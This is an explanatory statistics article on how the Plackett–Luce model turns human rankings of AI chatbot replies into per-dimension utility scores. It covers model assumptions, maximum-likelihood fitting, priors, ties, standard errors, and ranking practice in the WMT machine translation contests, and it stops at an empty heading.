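# Plackett–Luce utilities from human rankings in the multi-dimensional evaluation of AI models

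## The Plackett–Luce model and what its utilities mean

The Plackett–Luce model is a statistical model of rankings. It takes a collection of rankings, each made by one person, and gives every item a single number that summarises how high people tend to place it. Researchers have long applied it to sports results and consumer tests. People who evaluate AI systems use it because much of their evidence also consists of rankings.

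In a typical study, a team wants to compare six chatbots. Each rater reads three or four replies to the same prompt, without knowing which chatbot wrote which, and ranks them from best to worst. Often the rater ranks them separately on each of several dimensions, which are qualities such as coherence, empathy or trust. Different raters see different chatbots, they disagree, and a rater who saw the same replies a week later might rank them differently. From these rankings, the team wants one score per chatbot on each dimension.

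Rankings remove differences in how strictly people rate. On a five-point scale, one rater might give three replies 5, 4 and 3, while a stricter one gives the same replies 3, 2 and 1. They agree on the order, but a system's average depends on which of them rated it. Lenient raters also give mostly high marks, which leaves good systems tied, whereas a ranking makes the rater choose between them. A set of *r* items contains *r*(*r* − 1)/2 pairs (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*), so one ranking of four replies gives six comparisons. A choice between two replies gives only one, but it asks very little of the rater. Evaluators do collect ratings as well, which are simpler to gather and average and carry information that rankings lack: a rater can give three bad replies a 1 each, whereas a ranking of three bad replies looks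 exactly like a ranking of three good ones.

A single ranking shows the order of the items but not how far apart they are. The Plackett–Luce model estimates these distances from how much the rankings differ. It places two systems far apart if nearly everyone ranks them in the same order, and close together if their order often changes from one ranking to another.

### From one choice to a whole ranking

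The model starts from a single choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each item has a positive number attached to it, its worth, and that the chance of someone choosing an item from a set is the item's worth divided by the total worth of the set. Writing w(A) for the worth of A:

P(A chosen from A, B and C) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C))

A ranking is then a series of such choices. The rater picks the best item from everything on offer, then the best of what remains, and carries on until one item is left. Each of these picks is a choice stage. If the stages are independent of each other, the probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities at each stage. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, set the formula out in this way and note that Plackett also derived it, in 1975, which is how the model got its double name:

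P(A, then B, then C) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C)) × w(C) / w(C)

The last factor is always 1, since nobody has a choice about the last item.

Take three systems with worths 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At the first stage the worths total 1, so the rater picks A with probability 0.6. With A gone, the remaining worth is 0.4, and B's share of it is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. C comes last by default. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is therefore 0.6 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.45. Doing the same for the other five orders gives the full distribution:

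| Ranking | First stage | Second stage | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.3/0.4 | 0.450 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 | 0.6/0.7 | 0.257 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.1/0.4 | 0.150 |
| C, A, B | 0.1 | 0.6/0.9 | 0.067 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.1/0.7 | 0.043 |
| C, B, A | 0.1 | 0.3/0.9 | 0.033 |

Even the most probable order occurs less than half the time, although A has six times the worth of C. The model therefore predicts that many raters will disagree with the final ranking, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a rater was careless.

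With only two items there is one real choice, and the formula reduces to w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model for paired comparisons, published in 1952. For the systems above, it gives A a probability of 0.6/0.9, or two in three, of ranking above B. The three rankings in the table that put A above B have probabilities 0.450, 0.150 and 0.067, which add up to the same value, 0.667. So if the model is right, an evaluator can estimate the same worths from full rankings or from pairwise choices.

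Raters rarely see every system, but the formula can still be used. The rater may fully order the few items shown, which Turner and colleagues call a subset ranking, and the sums in the denominators then include only those items. In a "top *n*" ranking, the rater sees the whole list but ranks only the favourites, so the denominator at each stage must include every item not yet picked. Analysing a subset ranking as a top *n* ranking would wrongly imply that the rater preferred the items shown to items they never saw.

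The direction of the stages matters as well. Suppose raters work from the bottom up, discarding the worst item first, and the chance of discarding each item is proportional to one over its worth. The probabilities for every two-item comparison stay the same, but C now finishes last with probability 0.667, compared with 0.707 under the Plackett–Luce model (the first two rows of the table). The gap is small here, but it arises because the Plackett–Luce model assumes that people choose the best item first, then the best of the rest.

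### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The probability of picking A from a set, divided by the probability of picking B from the same set, is w(A)/w(B), because the total worth cancels. The odds between two items therefore do not depend on which other items are on offer. Anyone who uses the formula accepts this assumption, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce started from an axiom of this kind and derived the worths from it. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) restates the theorem that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom if and only if there are worths that reproduce them.

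*Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, a chapter of the manual for the statistics package Stata, gives a numerical example. People are twice as likely to take the car as to walk. A new bus service then takes a quarter of the trips. Under independence the car must remain twice as popular as walking, so the bus draws from both in proportion to their earlier shares, leaving the car with half of all trips and walking with a quarter.

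This assumption is convenient for evaluators. If one rater ranks systems A, B and C and another ranks A, D and E, the analyst can pool the two rankings because A's worth is the same in both. Without a similar assumption, each combination of systems would need its own analysis.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that people do not always choose as Luce's rule predicts. In his example, a listener chooses first between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, and then between the quartet and two performances of the Eighth under different conductors. Teachers now usually use buses instead. In the version in Rodríguez's lecture notes, half of travellers take a train and half take a red bus, so the two have equal worth. A blue bus then becomes available, identical to the red one except for its colour. Its worth must equal the red bus's, so Luce's rule gives each of the three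 options a probability of one third. The train's share would therefore fall from a half to a third, but in reality the train would presumably keep its half and the two buses would share the rest.

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, makes the same point with a pony and two bicycles of different colours. Luce's rule gives too high a combined probability to options that people see as similar. McFadden concludes that any model that reduces each option to one average value and ignores which options resemble each other has the same fault. Replacing Plackett–Luce with another such model would therefore not solve the problem.

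Something similar can happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose half the raters prefer terse replies and half prefer chatty ones, and the evaluation includes one terse system and two nearly identical chatty systems. The first group ranks the terse system first and the second group ranks it last, so it beats each chatty system exactly half the time. Let each chatty system have a worth of 1 and the terse system a worth of *t*. A ranking with the terse system first has probability *t*/(*t* + 2) × 1/2, and a ranking with it last has probability 1/(*t* + 2) × 1/(*t* + 1). With equal numbers of both kinds, the value of *t* that makes the data most probable solves 2*t*² + *t* − 2 = 0, which gives *t* ≈ 0.78. The fitted model therefore predicts that the terse system loses to each chatty system 56% of the time, although it actually lost only half the time. If one chatty system is removed from the study,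 the fit gives the remaining two systems equal worth. Families of models from a single developer are the obvious place to look for this effect.

### Utility as a fixed value plus noise

The same formula also follows from a random utility model of how people judge, which is where the term "utility" comes from. In such a model, each item has a fixed utility, random noise shifts it on each occasion, and the person ranks the items by the totals. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927 with normally distributed (bell-shaped) noise. The Plackett–Luce model is the version in which the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, independently for each item and with the same spread for all. An item's utility is then the natural logarithm of its worth, u(A) = ln w(A).

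The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell with a long right tail. The probability that the noise falls below *x* is exp(−e^(−*x*)), and its standard deviation is about 1.28. (The older literature is confusing on the name: Yellott calls it the double exponential and McFadden calls it the Weibull, but the formula is the same.)

Yellott's proof of a result he credits to Holman and Marley is easier to follow as a race between alarm clocks. Each system has a clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time, at an average rate equal to the system's worth. A short integral shows that A's clock rings first with probability w(A) divided by the total worth, which is Luce's rule. If we score each system by minus the logarithm of its waiting time, the first to ring has the highest score, and each score is the logarithm of the system's worth plus Gumbel noise. After the first clock rings,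 the remaining waiting times have the same distributions as they did at the start, because they are exponential. Luce's rule therefore applies again to the remaining systems for second place and each later place, which makes the order of ringing a Plackett–Luce ranking.

The Gumbel shape matters very little when people compare only two items at a time. Luce published a table in 1959 showing that his rule and Thurstone's normal noise make almost identical predictions for such comparisons. Yellott proved that other noise distributions also reproduce Luce's rule exactly for pairs, so pairwise choices cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel. If Luce's rule also holds for choices among three items, the noise must be Gumbel, provided that it is independent and has the same distribution for every item.

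He also found a more intuitive route to it. If someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered *k* identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. Within Thurstone's framework, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every *k*. The bus example breaks the symmetry by duplicating only one of the two options.

The random part, or "noise", includes error, but it can also reflect differences in taste between raters. McFadden notes that a model in which one person draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to one in which the researcher draws people at random, each with fixed tastes. We cannot distinguish the two from a single ranking per rater. In *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2018) compared cases where the source of the variation was fairly clear.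 They had 5,000 people's rankings of the same ten kinds of sushi, where people differ in taste. They also had 3,200 rankings of pictures by how many dots each contained, and 3,200 of sliding puzzles by how many moves each needed. Those two tasks have right answers, so the disagreement had to come from misjudgement.

They fitted a model with normal noise and a separate spread for each item to all three datasets, and it matched how often people ranked one item above another more closely than the Plackett–Luce model did. In the sushi data, sea urchin, which some people love and others find disgusting, had the widest spread, and the plain tuna roll had the narrowest. The Plackett–Luce model gives every item the same spread, so an AI system that divides its audience and one that everybody finds acceptable can get much the same utility. The spreads were more even in the dot and puzzle data, so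 the equal-spread assumption is probably more reasonable for qualities that raters perceive in the same way than for those on which their tastes differ.

The richer model needs more data, though. It had 20 parameters for the sushi data, which is few for 5,000 rankings but many for an evaluation with a few dozen. A small evaluation can reasonably stay with the simpler model, as long as nobody reads its utilities as a measure of consensus.

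### What the numbers do and do not fix

Multiplying every worth by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged, because the factor cancels. This is the same as adding a constant to every utility, so the zero point of utility is arbitrary and only differences have meaning. Analysts have to choose a zero point by convention, and may make the worths sum to 1, set one reference system's utility to zero, or make the utilities average zero. The three systems in the table have utilities of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 under the first convention, 1.79, 1.10 and 0 with C as the reference, and 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96 when centred on zero. All three sets describe the same model, with A ahead of B by 0.69 in each. A negative utility doesn't mean that a system is bad, and two studies' utilities for the same system can't be compared until analysts align the zero points.

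The unit is a convention too. Doubling every utility and the noise leaves the order of the totals unchanged, so rankings cannot separate the size of the quality differences from the size of the noise, which is called the scale. The usual remedy, given in the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial logit*, is to assume one scale for all items and all people and then fix its value. The Plackett–Luce model fixes it by using the standard Gumbel distribution. A utility difference is therefore a difference in quality relative to the noise in the judgements, and more careful raters would produce wider gaps between the same systems. The noise may also differ between dimensions, so a gap of 1 on coherence need not represent as large a difference in quality as a gap of 1 on trust.

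The most practical way to read a gap is as a win rate. Dividing the top and bottom of the two-item formula by w(A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

For a gap of 1 this is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. Equal utilities give 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The percentage rises more slowly as the gap grows. Gaps add, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. The model cannot represent a cycle in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so if the data contain one, the fitted utilities will not show it.

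These win rates apply to pairs of systems. A system one unit ahead of four equally matched rivals comes first in only about 40% of five-way rankings, because its worth is 2.72 and theirs add up to 4. A system can therefore be the best by a clear margin even if most raters don't put it first.

The word "utility" comes from economics, where, as Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, a utility function represents preferences that meet certain standards of consistency. In a Plackett–Luce fit, a utility is a statistical parameter and doesn't measure anyone's welfare. If a system has a utility of 1.2 on empathy, with the reference system at zero, then raters from this pool, looking at these outputs, tended to place the system above the reference when asked about empathy. This doesn't show that the system has feelings, that its users end up better off, or that its replies were good, since the best replies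 in a study would rank highest even if all of them were poor.

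## Fitting the model to a handful of rankings

The previous section assumed the worths were known, but an evaluator has only the rankings and must estimate the worths that best fit them. Suppose five raters rank replies from systems A, B and C for coherence. Three raters give the order A, B, C, one gives A, C, B, and one gives B, A, C.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the three worths. If the raters judge independently, the probability of seeing all five rankings is the product of their separate probabilities. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is easier to handle because products become sums:

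ℓ = 5 ln *a* + 4 ln *b* + ln *c* − 5 ln(*a* + *b* + *c*) − 4 ln(*b* + *c*) − ln(*a* + *c*)

The first three terms come from the raters' picks. A system is picked whenever it finishes above last place, which happened five times for A, four times for B and once for C. The other terms come from the options available at each pick. All five raters first chose among the three systems, then four chose between B and C, and one chose between A and C. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of worths that maximizes ℓ.

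### The MM algorithm

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives a method for finding the maximum using only simple arithmetic. Terms such as −ln(*a* + *b* + *c*) make the maximum hard to find because they tie the worths together. The method replaces each of these terms with a straight line that touches it at the current worths and lies below it everywhere else. The log-likelihood then splits into a separate piece for each system, and each piece is easy to maximise. The replacement equals the original log-likelihood at the current worths and never exceeds it, so any step that raises the replacement also raises the log-likelihood. MM stands for minorization (finding the lower function) and maximization.

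The result is a short rule, which the analyst applies to every system and then repeats:

new worth of A = (number of rankings in which A is not last) / (sum of 1/(total worth on offer) over the choice stages at which A is available)

Stages with only one system left do not count. Each system starts with a worth of 1/3. A was available at five first stages, where the total worth was 1, and at one second stage, where it was 2/3. Its new worth is 5/(5 + 1.5) = 0.769. B was available at five first stages and four second stages, which gives 4/(5 + 6) = 0.364. C was available at all ten stages, which gives 1/(5 + 7.5) = 0.080. Dividing the three new worths by their total gives 0.634, 0.300 and 0.066.

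Further updates take A's worth to 0.716, 0.754 and 0.775, and it converges to 0.809, with B at 0.154 and C at 0.037. Most of the increase in log-likelihood comes from the first update, which raises it from −8.96 to −5.43; the maximum is −5.05. Hunter describes this as typical of MM algorithms, which get close to the answer quickly and then slow down.

Ernst Zermelo published the paired-comparison version of this rule in 1929. Hunter tested the version for rankings on the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car-racing series, with 83 drivers and 36 races. The rule took 26 updates and about 0.22 million arithmetic operations. A modified form of Newton–Raphson, a standard general-purpose method, took 14.45 million operations. The choice of algorithm hardly matters in an evaluation of a dozen AI systems, because either would finish almost at once.

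The fitted worths correspond to utilities of 1.58, −0.08 and −1.51, centred on zero. The win rates they imply are close to the observed ones but do not match them exactly:

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A above B | 80% | 84% |
| A above C | 100% | 96% |
| B above C | 80% | 81% |

The maximum-likelihood fit instead makes each system's expected number of picks, given the sets the raters chose from, equal to its actual number. For A, the expected number is 5 × 0.809 from the first stages plus 0.956 from the one second stage that included A, which makes 5. The model cannot in general reproduce three separate win rates, because three systems have only two independent utility gaps between them.

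### When no finite estimate exists

A single rater, who ranked the models B, A, C, keeps A's utility finite. Without that ranking, the other four all have A first, so every increase in *a* makes them more probable. The log-likelihood then has no maximum, and A's utility goes to infinity. B and C can still be compared. Three of the four raters prefer B to C, so B's utility is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher. If we instead remove the ranking A, C, B, C is always last and its utility goes to minus infinity.

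L. R. Ford published the general condition in 1957. For every way of dividing the systems into two groups, some system in each group must rank above some system in the other at least once. We can check this by drawing an arrow from each system to every system it has beaten. The condition holds if we can follow the arrows from any system to any other. In the example, C never beat A, but C beat B once and B beat A once, so there is a route from C to A. Hunter shows that a unique, finite maximum likelihood estimate exists if and only if the condition holds.

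The condition also fails when no rater compares systems from different groups. If some raters compare only A with B and the others compare only C with D, the data contain no information about how A compares with C. Larger datasets can fail the condition too. The full NASCAR season had 87 drivers, but four of them came last in every race they entered, so Hunter had to drop them before fitting. An AI evaluation that fits each dimension separately has to meet the condition on every dimension. A system that comes first in every ranking for trust has no finite utility on that dimension, even if it has one on all the others.

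Software does not always warn the user. With its safeguards switched off, the PlackettLuce package for the statistical language R stops with an error. The corresponding function in scorio, a Python library that ranks AI models from right and wrong answers, never lets a worth fall below a tiny positive floor. It therefore returns an ordinary-looking number for a model that never wins, although the true estimate is infinite. (The function is called "plackett_luce", but it actually reduces the data to pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model.)

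### Pseudo-rankings, penalties and priors

All the usual remedies add information the raters did not supply. The PlackettLuce package adds a hypothetical system with a fixed worth. Each real system gets one win and one loss against it, and by default each of these pseudo-rankings counts as half a real one. A chain of wins then links every system to every other through the hypothetical one, so all the estimates are finite. In the five-rater example, the default shrinks the utilities to about 1.33, −0.06 and −1.26.

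Turner and colleagues point out that adding pseudo-rankings is equivalent to using a Bayesian prior, an assumption about the utilities made before any data arrive. This prior treats all systems alike and favours equal worth, which is reasonable when nobody has grounds to expect one system to win but harder to defend when the study includes a deliberately weak baseline. The package adds pseudo-rankings even when Ford's condition holds, because the shrinkage usually reduces both the bias and the variance of the estimates.

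Another remedy is to subtract from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows as the utilities move away from their average. The default in scorio is half the sum of the squared distances from the average, which is equivalent to a normal prior with variance 1. Under this prior, about two thirds of systems lie within one unit of the average. For the five rankings, the penalty gives utilities of 0.92, −0.04 and −0.88, pulling them toward the average much more strongly than the pseudo-rankings do.

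We can also estimate the spread of the utilities from the data. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, describe a Bradley–Terry model that does this by giving the standard deviation of the normal prior its own prior. HUMAINE, one of the evaluations covered later, uses a more elaborate hierarchical Bayesian model. For full rankings, Grishina and colleagues describe a gamma prior on the worths. One of its two parameters acts like a number of extra picks for every system.

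The choice of remedy matters most when a system is unbeaten, as A is in the four rankings that remain when the ranking B, A, C is removed. The default pseudo-rankings put A's utility about 2.6 above B's, for a predicted win rate of 93%. If each pseudo-ranking counts as a tenth of a real one, the gap is 4.0 and the win rate 98%. With the normal prior, the gap is 1.4 and the win rate 80%. The raters' data are identical in all three cases, so a published utility for an unbeaten system means little unless the evaluators also state the prior.

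Making the prior almost flat does not avoid the choice, since A's utility then climbs towards infinity again. It can also slow the fitting. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) proves that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior gets closer to flat.

### Adding partial rankings

A partial ranking adds only the stages at which its rater made a choice. Suppose a sixth rater sees replies from B and C and prefers C. This adds ln *c* − ln(*b* + *c*) to the log-likelihood. In the MM rule, C's count of picks rises from 1 to 2, and B and C each gain one stage in the denominator. With so few raters, refitting with this one extra ranking cuts B's lead over C from 1.43 to 0.73. If the sixth rater had instead seen all three replies and named only the best one, B, the extra term would be ln *b* − ln(*a* + *b* + *c*).

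One fit can combine rankings of different lengths, because the length of the list does not change the probability of ranking A above B. However, Turner and colleagues found that some software packages accept only full rankings of the items shown, while others accept only lists of favourites from the whole set.

The fit also accounts for the opposition each item faced, which an average rank does not. In the NASCAR data, R. Wallace had a worse average finish than T. Stewart (13.17 against 12.61) but a higher utility (2.06 against 1.83). This adjustment can produce odd results for items with few appearances. P. Jones entered one race, finished fourth and received a utility of 4.15, about twice that of M. Martin, who had the best average finish of the drivers who entered all 36 races. Jones's standard error was also larger, at 1.57 against Martin's 1.05. An AI system that joins an evaluation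 late, and so appears in few rankings, could have the same problem.

### Ties

The basic model gives ties a probability of zero, but raters often cannot say which of two replies is better. A quick fix is to count a tie as half a win for each reply, as Grishina and colleagues do for recommendation algorithms.

Allison and Christakis proposed a different treatment in 1994. They assumed the rater has a strict order in mind but has not revealed it, and added up the probabilities of all the orders that fit the answer. If a rater puts A first and ties B with C, the result is P(A, B, C) + P(A, C, B) = *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*). The model would assign the same probability if the rater had named only the best system. *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings* (Albagli, 2026) shows that an apparently more complex model for coarse rankings is algebraically the same as this treatment, so analysts can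 fit it with standard software.

The assumption seems wrong when two replies really are equally good. R. R. Davidson's model of 1970 makes a tie an outcome in its own right. For two systems, the probabilities are in these proportions:

A wins : B wins : tie = *a* : *b* : δ√(*ab*)

The parameter δ sets how common ties are. Two systems of equal worth tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), and the probability falls as their worths move apart. If there is no tie, the Bradley–Terry formula applies unchanged. In Davidson's example, people compared brands of chocolate pudding in pairs. Turner and colleagues fitted the model to those data and estimated δ at about 0.75, so two equally good puddings would tie about 27% of the time.

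Half-wins and Davidson's model can give different utilities. Suppose A beats B six times, loses twice and ties twice, and there are no other data. Davidson's model sets the odds between A and B at 6 to 2, a utility gap of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for both A and B makes the record 7 to 3, a utility gap of 0.85.

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extended the idea to longer lists. At each choice stage, the rater may pick one item or several tied items. The probability of picking a particular group of *t* items is proportional to

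δ*ₜ* × (product of their worths)^(1/*t*)

with δ₁ = 1. For three systems there are seven possible picks, whose proportions add up to

*D* = *a* + *b* + *c* + δ₂(√(*ab*) + √(*ac*) + √(*bc*)) + δ₃(*abc*)^(1/3)

A ranking with A first and the other two tied then has probability *a*/*D* × δ₂√(*bc*)/(*b* + *c* + δ₂√(*bc*)). As before, a tied pick adds a half to each system's total in a two-way tie and a third in a three-way tie.

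The number of terms in *D* grows quickly with the length of the list. Turner and colleagues expect their package to work well with ties of up to four items. When larger ties are common, they suggest a method that does not model ties explicitly.

Henderson (2022), in *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties*, uses the race between alarm clocks from the previous section but lets the clocks ring only at whole ticks. At each tick, each system's clock rings with its own fixed probability θ, and two clocks that first ring at the same tick produce a tie. The Plackett–Luce model is the limit as the ticks become very fine. Henderson's model needs no separate tie parameter, but it makes equally matched strong systems tie more often than equally matched weak ones, which may not be true of raters reading chatbot replies. Two systems with θ = 0.5 tie a third of the time and two with θ =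 0.1 tie only about 5% of the time, whereas Davidson's δ would give both pairs the same chance of a tie.

### Standard errors and the reference system

Standard errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum. A sharp peak means that small changes in the utilities would make the rankings much less probable, so the data pin the utilities down well. For the five raters, the peak is broad:

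| Gap | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A − B | 1.66 | 1.14 | −0.6 to 3.9 |
| A − C | 3.09 | 1.40 | 0.3 to 5.8 |
| B − C | 1.43 | 1.12 | −0.8 to 3.6 |

The interval for A and B corresponds to win rates for A between 36% and 98%, so the two could be equally good even though four of the five raters put A above B.

Even these intervals rely on an approximation that is accurate only with plenty of data. Hunter warns against treating the standard errors as the true standard deviations of the estimates, because in some repetitions of the study a system would win or lose every comparison, making its estimate infinite.

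A utility has no standard error until the analyst chooses a zero point. C's standard error is 1.40 with A as the reference system, 1.12 with B as the reference, and 0.76 with the average as zero. The data and fitted model are the same each time, but the standard error applies to a different comparison, with C compared to A, to B, or to the average of all three. The reference system gets no standard error, which can make its utility look perfectly known. The significance tests that software prints beside each utility also depend on this choice, since each tests only for a difference from the reference.

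The PlackettLuce package therefore offers quasi standard errors, which stay the same whichever system is the reference. In the example they are 1.00 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.98 for C. The standard error of the gap between two systems is the square root of the sum of their squared quasi standard errors. For A and C, this gives √(1.00² + 0.98²) = 1.40. The formula is exact for three systems and approximate for more. For the 87 NASCAR drivers, Turner and colleagues found that the approximate standard errors of the gaps were off by between −0.7% and +6.7%.

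### Resampling by rater

The formulas above treat every ranking as independent. This is probably wrong if each rater judges replies to twenty prompts, because one person's twenty rankings reflect the same tastes. Bootstrapping over raters can allow for this. The analyst draws raters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original study, keeps all the rankings of each rater drawn, and refits the model. The spread of the utilities over many repetitions shows how much the results depend on which people took part.

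With five raters, resampling usually fails. A resample has no finite estimate if it omits either the rater who ranked the models B, A, C or the one who ranked them A, C, B. The chance of omitting a particular rater is 0.8⁵ = 0.328, and the chance of omitting both is 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so the chance of omitting at least one is 0.328 + 0.328 − 0.078, or 58%. Hunter also considers simulating new rankings from the fitted model, but this is hardly better, because about 56% of simulated studies with five raters violate Ford's condition.

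Discarding the failed resamples would bias the result, since every remaining resample contains both of the dissenting raters. Hunter suggests giving each item a tiny fraction of a win against every other item before fitting, and pseudo-rankings have a similar effect. All the resamples then give finite utilities, but the outer ends of the intervals depend heavily on the weight of the added wins. Using more raters is a better remedy. With the same proportions of rankings, 21% of resamples fail with ten raters and under 1% with 25.

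Analysts who care about places more than gaps can also compute confidence sets for ranks, as the NARRA-Gym evaluation does.

### Full and partial likelihoods

*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) compares three ways to estimate utilities from full rankings. The first uses every choice stage, and the second uses only the top choice or the top few. The third, rank breaking, splits each ranking into pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model as if the pairs were independent. The machine translation contests in the next section use this method. For the five raters, rank breaking gives utilities of 1.63, 0 and −1.63, close to those from the full rankings.

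Han and Xu prove that the estimates from all three approaches converge on the true utilities as the number of items grows, provided that the Plackett–Luce model is correct, the utilities are bounded, the lists are limited in length and the comparisons connect the items well enough. Under stricter conditions, the errors also follow a normal distribution, which justifies the usual confidence intervals. Because the pairs from one ranking are not independent, rank breaking needs a different formula for its standard errors, which Han and Xu supply.

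In one simulation, with 200 items and about 5,800 rankings of three to six items each, the average standard error was 0.124 for the full likelihood, 0.131 for rank breaking, 0.159 for the top two choices and 0.220 for the top choice alone. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, rank breaking would need about 12% more rankings to match the full likelihood, and the top choice alone would need about three times as many. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time for every method.

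Computing the standard errors took 48 seconds for the full likelihood and less than one second for rank breaking, because Han and Xu's formula for the full likelihood averages over every possible order of each list. The curvature calculation used for the five raters avoids that step, so speed is a weak reason to discard part of the rankings in a small evaluation.

Uneven designs were a bigger problem. Han and Xu simulated 300 items, 30 of which formed a separate group, and kept adding comparisons within that group. The 95% intervals for its members contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The added data narrowed the intervals, but the estimated utilities still depended on the rest of the network, where the data were no better than before. An evaluation that compares a few popular systems with each other far more often than with the rest may have the same weakness.

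Agreement between the three approaches also depends on the model being right. In the previous section's example, half the raters put a terse system above two chatty ones and half put it below both, and the full likelihood gave it a worth of 0.78 against 1 for each rival. Rank breaking gives it 1, because it wins half its pairs. Using only top choices gives it 2, because it comes first in half the rankings. So the terse system ranks below, level with or above its rivals, depending on which parts of the rankings the analyst uses.

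## Machine translation contests: five-way rankings split into pairs

The organisers of the yearly WMT machine translation contests had to turn rankings into scores years before anyone ranked chatbot replies. WMT began in 2006 as the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation. Research groups run their systems on the same texts, and human raters judge the translations. Between 2007 and 2017, the organisers switched from scoring translations to ranking them, then back to scoring.

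### Fluency and adequacy in 2007

In 2007, evaluators usually scored each translation on two five-point scales. Fluency ran from incomprehensible to flawless, and adequacy measured how much of the meaning of a human reference translation the output preserved, from none to all. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared these scales with two kinds of ranking. More than 100 people spent a total of 330 hours judging the output of 15 research groups. In separate tasks, they scored fluency and adequacy, ranked up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst with ties allowed, and ranked translations of a short phrase within a sentence.

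The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree:

| Judgement | Identical answers | Expected by chance | Kappa, two raters | Kappa, same rater twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency score | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0.250 | 0.537 |
| Adequacy score | 38.0% | 20.0% | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Fluency, scores turned into an order | 52.0% | 33.3% | 0.281 | 0.535 |
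| Adequacy, scores turned into an order | 53.8% | 33.3% | 0.307 | 0.544 |
| Sentence ranking | 58.2% | 33.3% | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Phrase ranking | 69.3% | 33.3% | 0.540 | 0.738 |

Raters differ in strictness, so a fairer comparison first converts the scores into an order. Ranking sentences still leads, but by 0.07 to 0.09 rather than 0.12 to 0.15. It was also faster, taking 20 seconds per sentence against 26 for the two scores.

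Systems ranked in similar orders on fluency and adequacy. Across 12 combinations of language direction and text type, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that people have trouble separating the two qualities and that the distinction might be false. The correlations are weak evidence for this because each covers only five to eight systems, a better system may well improve on both qualities, and raters gave both scores on the same screen. The overall ranking sometimes differed from both. For Spanish parliamentary speeches translated into English, fluency and adequacy correlated at 0.93 with each other, but at only 0.57 and 0.45 with the overall ranking.

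The study recommended replacing the two scales with ranking. WMT made ranking its main method and so stopped measuring fluency and adequacy separately. Each rater now had to decide alone whether a fluent mistranslation was better than a clumsy but accurate translation.

### Five systems, ten results

*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) describes the protocol used in 2010. A rater saw a source sentence, a reference translation and the output of five randomly chosen systems, and gave each output a rank from 1 to 5. The organisers then recorded each ranking as ten pairwise results. For example, a ranking with two translations tied for second place and no other ties became nine wins and one tie. The average language direction had 962 rankings, which became 9,471 pairs.

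A system's official score was the share of its pairs that it won or tied. Bojar and colleagues objected that this rewards systems for resembling their rivals. In the English–Czech contest, the university system CU-BOJAR beat the commercial system PC-TRANS by 65.6% to 62.1% on the official score. When only outright wins were counted, PC-TRANS led by 49.4% to 45.0%, because CU-BOJAR tied much more often. Bojar and colleagues proposed ignoring ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses, which gives both systems about 57%.

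*Models of Translation Competitions* (Hopkins and May, 2013) gives a cleaner example of the problem. Systems A and B are equally good. Each wins a third of their meetings and the rest are ties, so both have an official score of 2/3. If B's makers also enter an identical copy, B always ties with it and B's score rises to 5/6, while A's stays at 2/3. The copy raises the score of the system it duplicates, unlike the blue bus in the first section, which took some of the train's share.

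The raters were another source of doubt. Bojar and colleagues had six people compare CU-BOJAR with another system, CU-TECTO, on 63 sentences. They preferred one system 125 times and the other 118 times, and all six gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. In the contest data, Bojar and colleagues also found a rater who had ranked two identical translations of the same sentence differently.

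### The dispute over the league table

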